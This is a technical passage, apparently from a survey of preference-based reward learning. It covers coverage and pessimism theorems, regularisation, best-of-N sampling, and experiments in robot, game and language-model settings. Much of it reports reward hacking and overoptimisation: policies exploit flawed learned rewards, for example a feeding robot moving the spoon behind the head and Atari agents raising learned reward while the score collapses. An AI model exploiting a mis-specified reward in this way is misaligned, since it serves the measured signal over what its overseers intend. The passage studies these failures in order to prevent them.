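In the four-option example, with v = 0, the factor multiplying f is about 1 for a₄, because almost every comparison bears on the second feature. It is about √n for a₁ and a₂, because only one comparison in n bears on the first. Since f shrinks as 1/√n, the penalty on a₄ disappears as data accumulate, while the penalty on a₁ and a₂ stays constant. The last column of the table uses f = 2.5/√n, just wide enough to include the true weights after the misleading label. The learner now picks a₄. With fewer than 625 comparisons, the penalty on a₄ would exceed its estimated reward of 0.1, and the learner would settle for a₃ at a cost of 0.1. (The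 f that the theorem prescribes is far larger than ours, so a learner that followed it to the letter would need many more comparisons.)

Theorem 3.2 bounds the pessimistic policy's loss relative to the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖

where φ* is the best policy's average feature vector. The last factor measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The coverage of other policies doesn't appear, and the proof explains why. As long as the plausible set contains the true weights, no policy's score exceeds its true reward. The chosen policy scores at least as high as the best one, so its true reward is at least the best policy's score. It can therefore lose no more than the gap between the best policy's true reward and that score, which is at most twice the best policy's penalty. A maximum-likelihood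 policy has no such protection, because a single overrated option anywhere can attract it.

The reference vector v removes features that all the options share. Zhu and colleagues take two options with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, but that information isn't needed to choose between them. With v = 0, the coverage factor still grows without limit as λ goes to zero, because the comparison does not cover the first feature. With v = (1, 0), the factor is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

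Pessimism stops helping when the data don't cover the good option. Suppose the first true weight were 1 instead of −1, so that a₁ was the best option with a reward of 1.1. The label in favour of a₂ would then be correct, but the dataset would be identical to the misleading one. The pessimistic learner would compute the same scores, pick a₄ and lose 1.0, and more comparisons of a₁ with a₂ wouldn't change its choice. A maximum-likelihood policy would pick a₁ nearly three times in four and do better on average. The coverage factor for a₁ is about √n, which cancels the 1/√n in the bound, so Theorem 3.2 gives no useful guarantee here. For the same reason, a pessimistic robot would never leave its usual route for the fast one past the vase, even if its owner didn't mind.

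The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so pessimism yields a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues prove that little improvement is possible. Once n is large enough, every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage factor is at most Λ.

### The connectivity degree

Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of coverage to reward functions that aren't weighted sums. Write Δf for the reward gap that a candidate f predicts between two options. The connectivity degree of a dataset is

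λ_conn = the minimum, over pairs of candidates f and g, of

(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the options in use)

The numerator of λ_conn measures how much two candidate reward models differ on the training comparisons, and the denominator measures how much they differ where the reward model will be used. Pukdee and colleagues compute the variance separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt has no effect. If λ_conn is close to zero, there are two candidates that are nearly the same on the training comparisons but still differ where the reward model will be used.

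For weighted sums the minimum has an exact value. If the features have mean zero over the options in use, λ_conn is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2)

where Σ_P is the covariance of the compared feature differences and Σ_Q that of the features in use. When the features in use are uncorrelated and have variance 1, this is simply the average squared feature difference along the least covered direction, and an uncovered direction makes it zero. In the four-option example, with all the options used equally often, λ_conn is 4/n. Each extra comparison of a₁ with a₂ therefore lowers it.

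Their error theorem bounds the mean squared error of the predicted gaps, over pairs of options in use, by a complexity term divided by λ_conn, up to a constant. The complexity term depends on how flexible the class of reward functions is and typically falls as 1/√n. In the four-option example, λ_conn is 4/n, so the bound grows as √n and gives no guarantee.

The theorem leads to a bound on accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. For any threshold k,

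accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² λ_conn)

where D is a constant. A reward model can reverse a pair only if its error on the gap is at least as large as the gap. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of k or more is at most the mean squared error divided by k². If 90% of pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.01, for example, at least 86% of pairs come out in the right order. Wide gaps (which the paper calls margins) and good connectivity therefore both help, and a shortage of either can make the bound useless.

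Pukdee and colleagues tested this on the same kind of 16-item simulation in which they measured learning rates. They kept the true reward fixed and varied which items were compared by drawing the losing item with probability proportional to e^(αr), where r is the item's true reward. Nearly all comparisons involve a few top items when α is large and positive, or a few poor ones when it is large and negative. The estimated connectivity peaked at 3.97 for α = −0.5 and fell to 0.033 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16.

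Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Narrow gaps between the true rewards explain this asymmetry better than the worst-case definition of λ_conn, to which Pukdee and colleagues attribute it. A low λ_conn means that some reward functions are hard to learn, but the true one may not be among them. That would explain good accuracy at low connectivity, but they observed poor accuracy there. Two of their other simulations support the explanation based on narrow gaps. When they spaced the true rewards evenly without changing their order, accuracy rose markedly in small datasets. When they chose the comparisons to maximise connectivity, accuracy improved only if the true rewards were far apart.

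The estimates of λ_conn may contribute too. The researchers search for the worst pair of candidates by gradient descent, and if the search misses that pair, the estimate is too high. Repeated estimates varied by about 10% or less for α between −4 and 4, but by 44% at α = 16 and 96% at α = −16. A richer class of reward functions can only lower the true value, so if connectivity is poor for the linear class, it will be no better for a neural network. The researchers therefore suggest that developers check the linear class first. They also applied the linear version to real preference datasets.

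### When a low average error is enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. Whether a low average error leads to a good policy depends on how far the policy moves from the distribution behind those data. Let ε² be the average squared error on responses drawn from a base policy, such as the language model before preference training. For any other policy π, define the coverage number

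C(π) = the average, over π's responses, of (probability under π) / (probability under the base policy)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on π's responses is at most √(C(π) × ε²). If the base policy gives every response a probability of at least p, then C(π) is at most 1/p for every policy, and the highest-scoring policy loses at most 2ε/√p. A low enough average error therefore guarantees a good policy, but how low it must be depends on the probability of the rarest response, which is tiny in a language model. For example, a response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

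For an error level fixed in advance, the guarantee can fail badly. Suppose the base policy produces one response once in 10,000 times. Its true reward is −5, but the reward model gives it 5, and every other response has a true and learned reward of 0. The average squared error is 100/10,000 = 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is 0.1. A policy that maximises the learned reward always produces this response and gets a true reward of −5. Collecting labels on the base policy's responses will rarely reveal the problem, since a dataset of 1,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of not including the response.

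*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that in sequential decision problems, a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees a low worst-case loss. It also proves that for any fixed error level, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a policy with a large loss. The paper shows that similar problems persist when developers regularise the policy by penalising it for moving away from its starting point.

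Using the same reward model differently does not remove the difficulty. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows this for any method that can sample from the base policy and query the reward model. For any coverage number C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a true reward and a reward model with average squared error ε² for which the method loses at least √(Cε²)/4 relative to a policy with coverage number C or less. If C = 10,000 and ε² = 0.01, the loss is at least 2.5.

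The average squared error also counts any harmless constant added to every score for one prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts each prompt's average error and shows that a bound on the remaining error, combined with coverage, limits the policy's loss. The paper fits its reward model to numerical ratings rather than choices, but this step doesn't depend on how the model is fitted.

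### What regularisation changes

The usual regulariser is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers multiply it by a strength β and subtract it from the learned reward. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(reward/β). In the example above, the bad response has a probability of 1.5% at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.25. Putting all the probability on a one-in-10,000 response adds only 9.2 (the natural logarithm of 10,000) to the KL divergence, so a modest scoring error can outweigh the penalty.

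The KL penalty preserves some coverage. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds how well a KL-regularised policy trained on the learned reward covers the one that the true reward would have produced. If the learned rewards are within 1 of the true ones, apart from a shared constant, the coverage number is at most e^(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1. With a strong penalty (large β), fresh comparisons drawn from the trained policy should include the responses that the true reward favours, even though the reward model is wrong. With a weak penalty, the bound is too large to ensure this.

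*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes adding a chi-squared penalty, which equals C(π) − 1 for a policy π. For moving entirely to the bad response, this penalty is 9,999, while the KL penalty is 9.2. At β = 0.5, the bad response has a probability of 0.06% with the chi-squared penalty alone and 69% with KL. The paper proves that its method acts as a form of pessimism and that its guarantee depends only on how well the base policy covers the policy we want to match. For methods without pessimism, such as direct preference optimisation (which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model), the guarantee depends on how well the base policy covers all policies.

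The drawback is the same as before. A truly excellent response with a reward of 5 and the same base probability would also end up at 0.06%, because the penalty depends on rarity and is the same for a rare mistake as for a rare success.

Best-of-N sampling, the simplest way to use a reward model, draws N responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. In the example, the bad response appears in 1% of batches of 100 and 63% of batches of 10,000, so drawing more samples makes the result worse. Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen in general once N passes a critical value. Their alternative uses chi-squared regularisation when selecting among the samples, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

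### How much the worst cases imply

Like the square-root bounds, the upper bounds on a policy's loss may be far above the actual loss. The impossibility results show that there is some problem on which a method, or every method, fails. This rules out a general guarantee, but the results don't show how often such problems occur. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, chose a dataset with a single comparison on the feature that mattered most.

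The loss from picking the top-scoring response depends heavily on which responses the errors affect. If a reward model has the same typical error of 0.1, but its errors are independent, normally distributed and unrelated to the true rewards, the largest overestimate in a batch of 10,000 responses is about 0.39 on average. Picking the top scorer then loses no more than that, on average, relative to the best response in the batch. When all the error is on one rare, bad response, the average loss at the same batch size is 3.2.

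The proof about uncovered directions holds for every dataset that lacks the direction, not only in a worst case, whatever the true reward is and however people answer. The amount of damage depends on the options in use.

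## Experiments with simulated robots and games

The theorems prove that a reward model can fit its comparisons well and still produce a policy that performs poorly, but they don't show that this happens in practice. Researchers can test for this in simulators. They write down a reward function, usually called the gold reward, use it to label the comparisons, and later use it to grade the policy trained on the learned reward. Labeling comparisons this way takes almost no time or money, so researchers can make a dataset as large as they like and see whether the failures go away.

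### Early signs in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues normally collected labels throughout training, on clips of the agent's current behavior. They also trained agents on simulated labels collected only at the start, and those agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on forever. The reward model had captured only part of the gold reward, because the first clips came from an untrained agent, and as it improved it reached situations unlike those in the clips.

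*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) froze reward models from successful runs on nine games and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents that had trained alongside the reward model. Their learned reward kept rising while their game score collapsed. This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, in which training raises the learned reward so far that the gold reward, here the game score, stalls or falls.

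The same reward models had worked in the runs that produced them. During those runs, new labels could lower the reward for an exploit soon after the agent began to use it, whereas a new agent could find exploits that nobody had labelled. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only after labelling had stopped.

### Accurate reward models and bad policies

Both papers were mainly about getting the method to work, while *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) focused on the failure. It used three simulated robot-arm tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

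For each task, they trained an expert policy on the gold reward and then made it act at random on 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its steps. The resulting trajectories ranged from skilled to very poor. They compared every pair of trajectories and always preferred the one with the higher gold reward, so the labels had no noise. This gave 780 comparisons from 40 trajectories, 7,140 from 120 and 52,326 from 324. They trained a small neural network on these comparisons to predict the reward, then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The test set had 1,770 comparisons among 60 new trajectories. The table shows the results for the largest datasets, averaged over three runs.

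| Task | Test accuracy | Policy trained on | Learned reward | Gold reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | gold reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | gold reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | gold reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

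The reward models ordered at least 92.8% of the test pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them performed poorly. In every task the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the reinforcement learning algorithm was not at fault. Tien and colleagues call it reward misidentification when a reward model has low error on test comparisons but a policy that optimises it performs poorly. The test comparisons did not reveal the problem because their trajectories came from the same noisy expert as the training data.

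In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, states with high angular velocity had slightly higher gold reward on average, and the reward network gave velocity a small positive weight. This weight caused little error on the training trajectories, but the policy could spin the arm fast enough to make the error very large.

### How the feeding robot went wrong

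The Feeding failure is easier to follow in one dimension. Let d be the spoon's position on a line running from front to back through the person's head, negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The gold reward includes the term −|d|, which penalizes distance from the mouth.

When the spoon is 30 centimetres in front of the mouth, the signed distance d is −30, and so is −|d|. At the mouth both are zero. A reward model that uses d instead of −|d| therefore agrees with the gold reward everywhere in front of the face, where nearly all the training trajectories stayed. The two rewards differ behind the head. At 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the distance term of the gold reward is −20, while d is 20.

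The network learned something close to the signed version. Its score rose almost steadily with d, whereas a correct score would have started to fall once the spoon reached the mouth. The network still ranked spilling the food below feeding the person, so it looked sensible on the test set. The reinforcement learning algorithm then searched for the highest score and moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

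If we treat d and minus its absolute value as two features, the data barely cover the direction that separates them. The random actions did put some spoons behind the head, but these few cases hardly affected the network's average loss, so training did little to make the network fit them.

Removing irrelevant inputs doesn't help with this problem, because the gold reward depends on the spoon's position. Removing them helped a lot in Reacher, where the gold reward depends only on the torques and the tip's distance from the target, but the network also received joint angles, angular velocities and the target's coordinates. The policy improved almost linearly as the researchers removed these distractors, while test accuracy rose only slightly.

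### What 67 times more comparisons bought

| Task | Measure | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Test accuracy | 93.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| | Success rate | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Feeding | Test accuracy | 89.1% | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| | Success rate | 6% | 44% | 60% |
| Itch Scratching | Test accuracy | 86.9% | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| | Success rate | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The results on Reacher and Itch Scratching support the claim that more comparisons of the same kind don't fix the problem. Training also failed at every dataset size on a fourth task, landing a simulated spacecraft. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward got a gold reward of −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the gold reward itself.

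The number of comparisons overstates how much the data grew, though. The largest dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many trajectories. Since the labels had no noise, they encode a ranking of the 324 trajectories, and the 323 comparisons between neighbours in that ranking imply the other 52,003. So the experiment is a weaker test of data quantity than it looks, although it's a fair test of adding trajectories from the same source.

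Feeding improved a good deal with more data, and another result in the paper suggests that the failure there is even easier to fix. In an experiment on hidden information, a reward model that received all the relevant inputs led to a Feeding success rate of 97.3%. The paper doesn't explain why this is so much higher than 60%. The likely reason is a larger network, because the paper reports the same divergence from the training data, 4.732, for this model and for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. Feeding with the largest dataset was also the only case in which performance rose steadily with network size. If network size is the reason, the data contained enough evidence about what lies behind the head, and the smaller network failed to use it.

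More comparisons also improved the reward model for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy (1,608) than for the good one (1,101). With 52,326, it was higher for the good policy (816 against 191), but the reinforcement learning algorithm then failed to find a good policy. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the simplicity of the task. The gold reward depends essentially on forward speed, and the network received speed as an input.

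### Closer on the training data, further away in use

Test accuracy did not reliably predict how good the resulting policy would be. With noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data. To see why, Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the gold reward using EPIC, a distance designed to ignore differences that don't affect which policy is best. The distance depends on the states and actions used to compute it, so they computed it once on the reward model's training data and once on the states and actions the agent encountered during reinforcement learning.

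| Reward model | Distance on training data | Distance during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| All relevant inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food information hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The rows form pairs, and comparisons across pairs mean little because the last column is measured on different states for each pair. In each of the first two pairs, the model closer to the gold reward on the training data is further from it on the states the policy reaches. Choosing between the two models by their fit to held-out data would therefore select the wrong one.

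The noisy labels in the table followed the Bradley–Terry model, and only about 2.8% of them differed from the noiseless ones, but the policies became much worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem that such noise reduces ambiguity about the reward, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and doesn't apply to states that the data don't cover. On the training data, where the theorem is relevant, the noisy labels did give a slightly better reward function. Tien and colleagues also tried a judge who discounts the early part of each trajectory, one who skips pairs in which both trajectories are bad, and one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Noise generally made misidentification worse, and adding more noisy comparisons appeared to hurt. The results are averages over three runs, so it's hard to know how far to trust that last finding.

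### Keeping the policy near the data, or the data near the policy

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the region that the comparisons cover. They trained a discriminator network to tell the reward model's training data from the states that a policy had reached, and used its output to estimate the KL divergence between them. They then subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. None of the four multiples they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. The agent learned to exploit the discriminator as well, and performance got worse.

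This is weak evidence against KL penalties in general. The researchers trained the discriminator in advance and didn't update it, so it could be wrong about new behaviour, just as the reward model was. Developers of language models can use the probabilities the model assigns to its responses to compute the divergence, so they don't need a second network to estimate it.

The other response is to label the policy's own behavior. In a preliminary trial, Tien and colleagues sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original trajectories, added the results to the dataset, and briefly trained the reward model and policy further. After 50 rounds and 500 new trajectories, test error was still very low and the policy was still poor.

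This conflicts with the Atari results, where fresh labels did prevent lasting exploitation. Two differences may explain the conflict. Each cycle here made only small adjustments to a network that had already learned the wrong reward, and some of these reward functions were hard to learn from any of the datasets. There is little evidence for either explanation so far, and a single trial of this kind can't show how many new trajectories would have been enough.

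Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) later had more success by choosing comparisons differently in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start from a flawed reward function written by a person and learn a correction to it by comparing trajectories from the current policy with trajectories from a fixed reference policy, which need not be very good. They tested this with simulated labels on pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, highway traffic and a small gridworld. Their method matched or beat reward models learned from scratch in all four, usually with far fewer comparisons. Some of the models learned from scratch led to worse policies when trained on more comparisons, because a small change in the reward function can cause a large change in the policy.

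Even comparisons aimed at the right behaviour don't fully determine the reward. If the reference policy wins, the learner can either raise the reward of its actions or lower the reward of the other policy's actions, since both change the gap in the same way. With the ordinary loss, the learner gave too much reward to some of the reference policy's poor actions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added penalties that favour lowering the loser's reward, which suits hand-written rewards that are too high. In the insulin task, training the policy for longer than it was trained during the repair eventually made it worse again.

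### Building the ambiguity in on purpose

In the experiments described so far, misleading correlations arose by accident. Other researchers have introduced them deliberately, so that they know exactly which wrong reward function also fits the data.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small gridworld tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. Calm water is therefore a good sign of arrival on a trajectory that goes straight to the goal and stops there, but an agent that optimises for calm water can stand still anywhere.

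In the simplest of these tasks, the standard method's return averaged 12.9 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.2. Chen and colleagues' method, which chooses informative trajectories and sorts them into a full ranking, raised the average to 18.1 and cut the standard deviation to 2.2. They attribute the differences between methods to how often a run settled on the false goal. The scatter between seeds reflects epistemic uncertainty, because the data fit both goals and which one the network learns depends on chance. The gains on other tasks were mostly smaller, and the statistical evidence for them is modest.

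In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made size and colour perfectly correlated. A robot arm has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for any one task, the larger cube always has the same colour, so size and colour explain the labels equally well. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table gives the accuracy of a standard reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons per task, with either numerical measurements of the scene or camera images as input.

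| Task | Measurements, training colours | Measurements, swapped | Images, training colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

An accuracy of 5% means that the network had learned colour almost perfectly. The same ambiguity did much less damage with numerical measurements, and hardly any in the Push task. When the data allow two answers, which one a network learns evidently depends on which is easier to extract from its inputs. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely improved the standard methods.

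Two changes to the data did help. The larger cube was red in Pick and Pull but blue in Push and Place, so training one network on all four tasks weakened the link between size and colour. With images, this raised accuracy when the colours were swapped to 53% for Pick and 59% for Pull. Hwang and colleagues then added a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the network to predict the preference from the part of its representation that aligns with the reason. Accuracy in their better variant rose to 96–100% on all four tasks.

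The network that reads the trajectories starts with no link between the words and what they refer to, and within one task it could attach them to colour as easily as to size. The reason probably works because it is the same in all four tasks while the colours differ, so only size fits the combined data. With numerical measurements and two tasks, doubling the dataset from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised the accuracy on Pick from 82% to 91%, so extra comparisons became useful once the ambiguity was gone.

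### Failures that have other causes

Some failures in these experiments come from missing information rather than missing coverage. In one version of Feeding, Tien and colleagues hid all information about the food from the reward model. The resulting policy learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy that also couldn't see the food but was trained on the gold reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was necessary for learning the reward but not for acting well.

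This kind of failure looks different in the table of distances, because hiding the food raised the distance from the gold reward on the training data from 0.165 to 0.684. A developer therefore has some chance of noticing it before training a policy. Fixing it requires giving the reward model the missing input, since more trajectories from any source wouldn't help.

Itch Scratching shows a third problem. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target some distance from its previous point of contact and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs contained all the information needed to detect this, but it still failed with more data, a larger network, noiseless labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input recording whether a scratch had just happened. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout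 a trajectory instead of a rule that involves many variables at once.

Skilled scratching was in the training trajectories, so this isn't an uncovered direction, though we might still call it a lack of data because a far larger or more varied dataset would presumably teach the rule. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) argues that people should teach a robot difficult features separately. In its example, a person wants the robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, but a single demonstration would also fit a preference for upright cups or curved paths. She can instead move the arm away from the laptop a few times to show what "distance from the laptop" means. Rewards built on features learned this way mostly generalised better than rewards learned from the raw state. The study used demonstrations and corrections, so it supports the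 same advice for comparisons only by analogy.

### Trajectories that never happened

When features are correlated in real trajectories, we can invent trajectories in which they vary independently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, do this with a method called EARS. Language models first design a small set of features for the task. For a pandemic, these might include the share of people who are critically ill and the severity of the lockdown. Each imagined trajectory is a list of feature totals, each drawn independently from a plausible range. A judge compares pairs that differ in at most two features, and the learner fits a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The pairs can include trade-offs that no existing policy has faced, such as the (5, −5) pair that would have settled the question of the vase.

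EARS needed far fewer simulated labels than a neural network trained on comparisons of real trajectories. It also matched or beat a second network that received only the summed raw observations of each real trajectory. These results can't all be credited to coverage, because EARS also had better features, a simpler reward model and pairs selected for their uncertainty, while the pairs of real trajectories were chosen at random.

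In a more controlled test, the researchers drew imagined trajectories from the raw observations instead of the designed features. The rank correlation between learned and gold rewards fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for another. Every raw observation varied independently, so in principle the comparisons could cover every direction. But many of those directions were irrelevant, and the selection rule wasted comparisons on pairs that differed along them.

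The evaluation of EARS is rather generous. The gold reward can't score imagined trajectories directly, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a substitute to the same 500 real trajectories that they later used for evaluation. They also trained no policies on the learned reward, and measured only how well it ranks trajectories, using a rank correlation. Without ties, this correlation is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one. By this measure, the reward models that failed in Tien and colleagues' experiments would have scored 0.93, 0.95 and 0.86 on their own test sets, while EARS with noisy labels scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and insulin tasks.

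### What simulated labels leave out

These are failures of the learning method, since the labels came from a known reward and the researchers could check the result against it. The experiments don't establish how often such failures would occur with human labels, because researchers chose the tasks, and in some cases the correlations, that they expected to cause problems. The simulated judges also made only a few simple kinds of mistakes, and their answers were always based on one fixed reward function.

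The two Atari papers compared human and simulated labels directly. Christiano and colleagues found that on most games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. One possible reason they give is that contractors worked at uneven rates, which can concentrate the labels in narrow parts of the game. A simulated judge answers at once, so it doesn't cause this problem. But human labels clearly beat simulated ones for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because people were told to favour clips in which it was standing upright.

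People can also want something other than what the experiment measures. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge in the study by Ibarz and colleagues penalised the character's death, which the game's score ignores. Human judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, probably to encourage it. But the learned reward caused the agent to get stuck in places where it repeated the same fruitless movements.

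## Language-model experiments with a simulated annotator

Nobody can write down a reward function for the helpfulness of an answer, as researchers can for a simulated robot task, so language-model experiments often use a large reward model, itself trained on human judgements, as the gold reward. This model labels pairs of responses in place of a human annotator. Researchers train smaller reward models on the labels, optimise against one of these smaller models, and score the result with the large one.

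The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, and the learned reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers kept 10,000 of these pairs for testing.

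The gold model is only an approximation of human judgement, so a policy may raise the gold reward without giving better answers, and the experiments don't measure whether this happens. Gao and colleagues also warn that the errors of different reward models may be correlated, and a policy that exploits an error shared by the learned and gold models will appear to have improved.

### Best-of-N selection

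The cheapest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. The usual measure of how far this moves the policy is

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the base policy's output that has a lower learned reward than a given response. For a random response, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N responses, u has density N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 responses must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the responses that best-of-N returns, which is log N + (N − 1) × the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

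The divergence is 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at 100, 5.9 at 1,000 and 10.0 at 60,000. Because it grows slowly with N, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends best-of-N only for small amounts of optimisation, and reinforcement learning for larger amounts.

The derivation assumes that the same response never comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. If the base policy has two responses, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, which should hold for most long answers.

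Researchers don't need a new batch of responses for every N. They can draw one large pool of S responses and rank it by learned reward. The response in position i, counting from the worst, is the best of a random subset of N responses with probability

(i − 1 choose N − 1) / (S choose N)

and the average gold reward with these weights estimates the result of best-of-N.

### Gold reward rises and then falls

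Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward first rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and measuring gold reward from the initial policy's average, they fitted

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). The researchers chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later.

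Individual prompts can behave quite differently from the average. To the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. Its learned reward was much higher, 0.90 against 0.23, but its gold reward was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, slightly above the sponge. (Most people would probably disagree with the gold model about this.)

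Random error in the learned reward is not enough to explain the fall in gold reward. If the learned reward is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then the expected gold reward rises by half of any increase in the learned reward. For it to fall, the errors must get worse in the region that optimisation reaches. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model favours length beyond the point where it helps.

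The fall also occurs when the true reward doesn't come from a model. Huang and colleagues applied best-of-N to school mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy rose and then fell as N grew.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same change in gold reward, so equal divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimisation. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold reward at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

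### More comparisons, less overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train reward models. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, and larger reward models generally improved faster.

A small dataset also means fewer training steps, so the researchers checked whether extra steps alone would help. The logistic loss on held-out data was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 comparisons. Guessing gives 0.693. Training for four passes didn't change the gold reward, but the larger dataset raised it substantially, so the reward models were limited by the amount of data rather than the number of training steps.

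Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the design with open models and 25% of the labels wrong. They found that ensembles added to the gains from more data.

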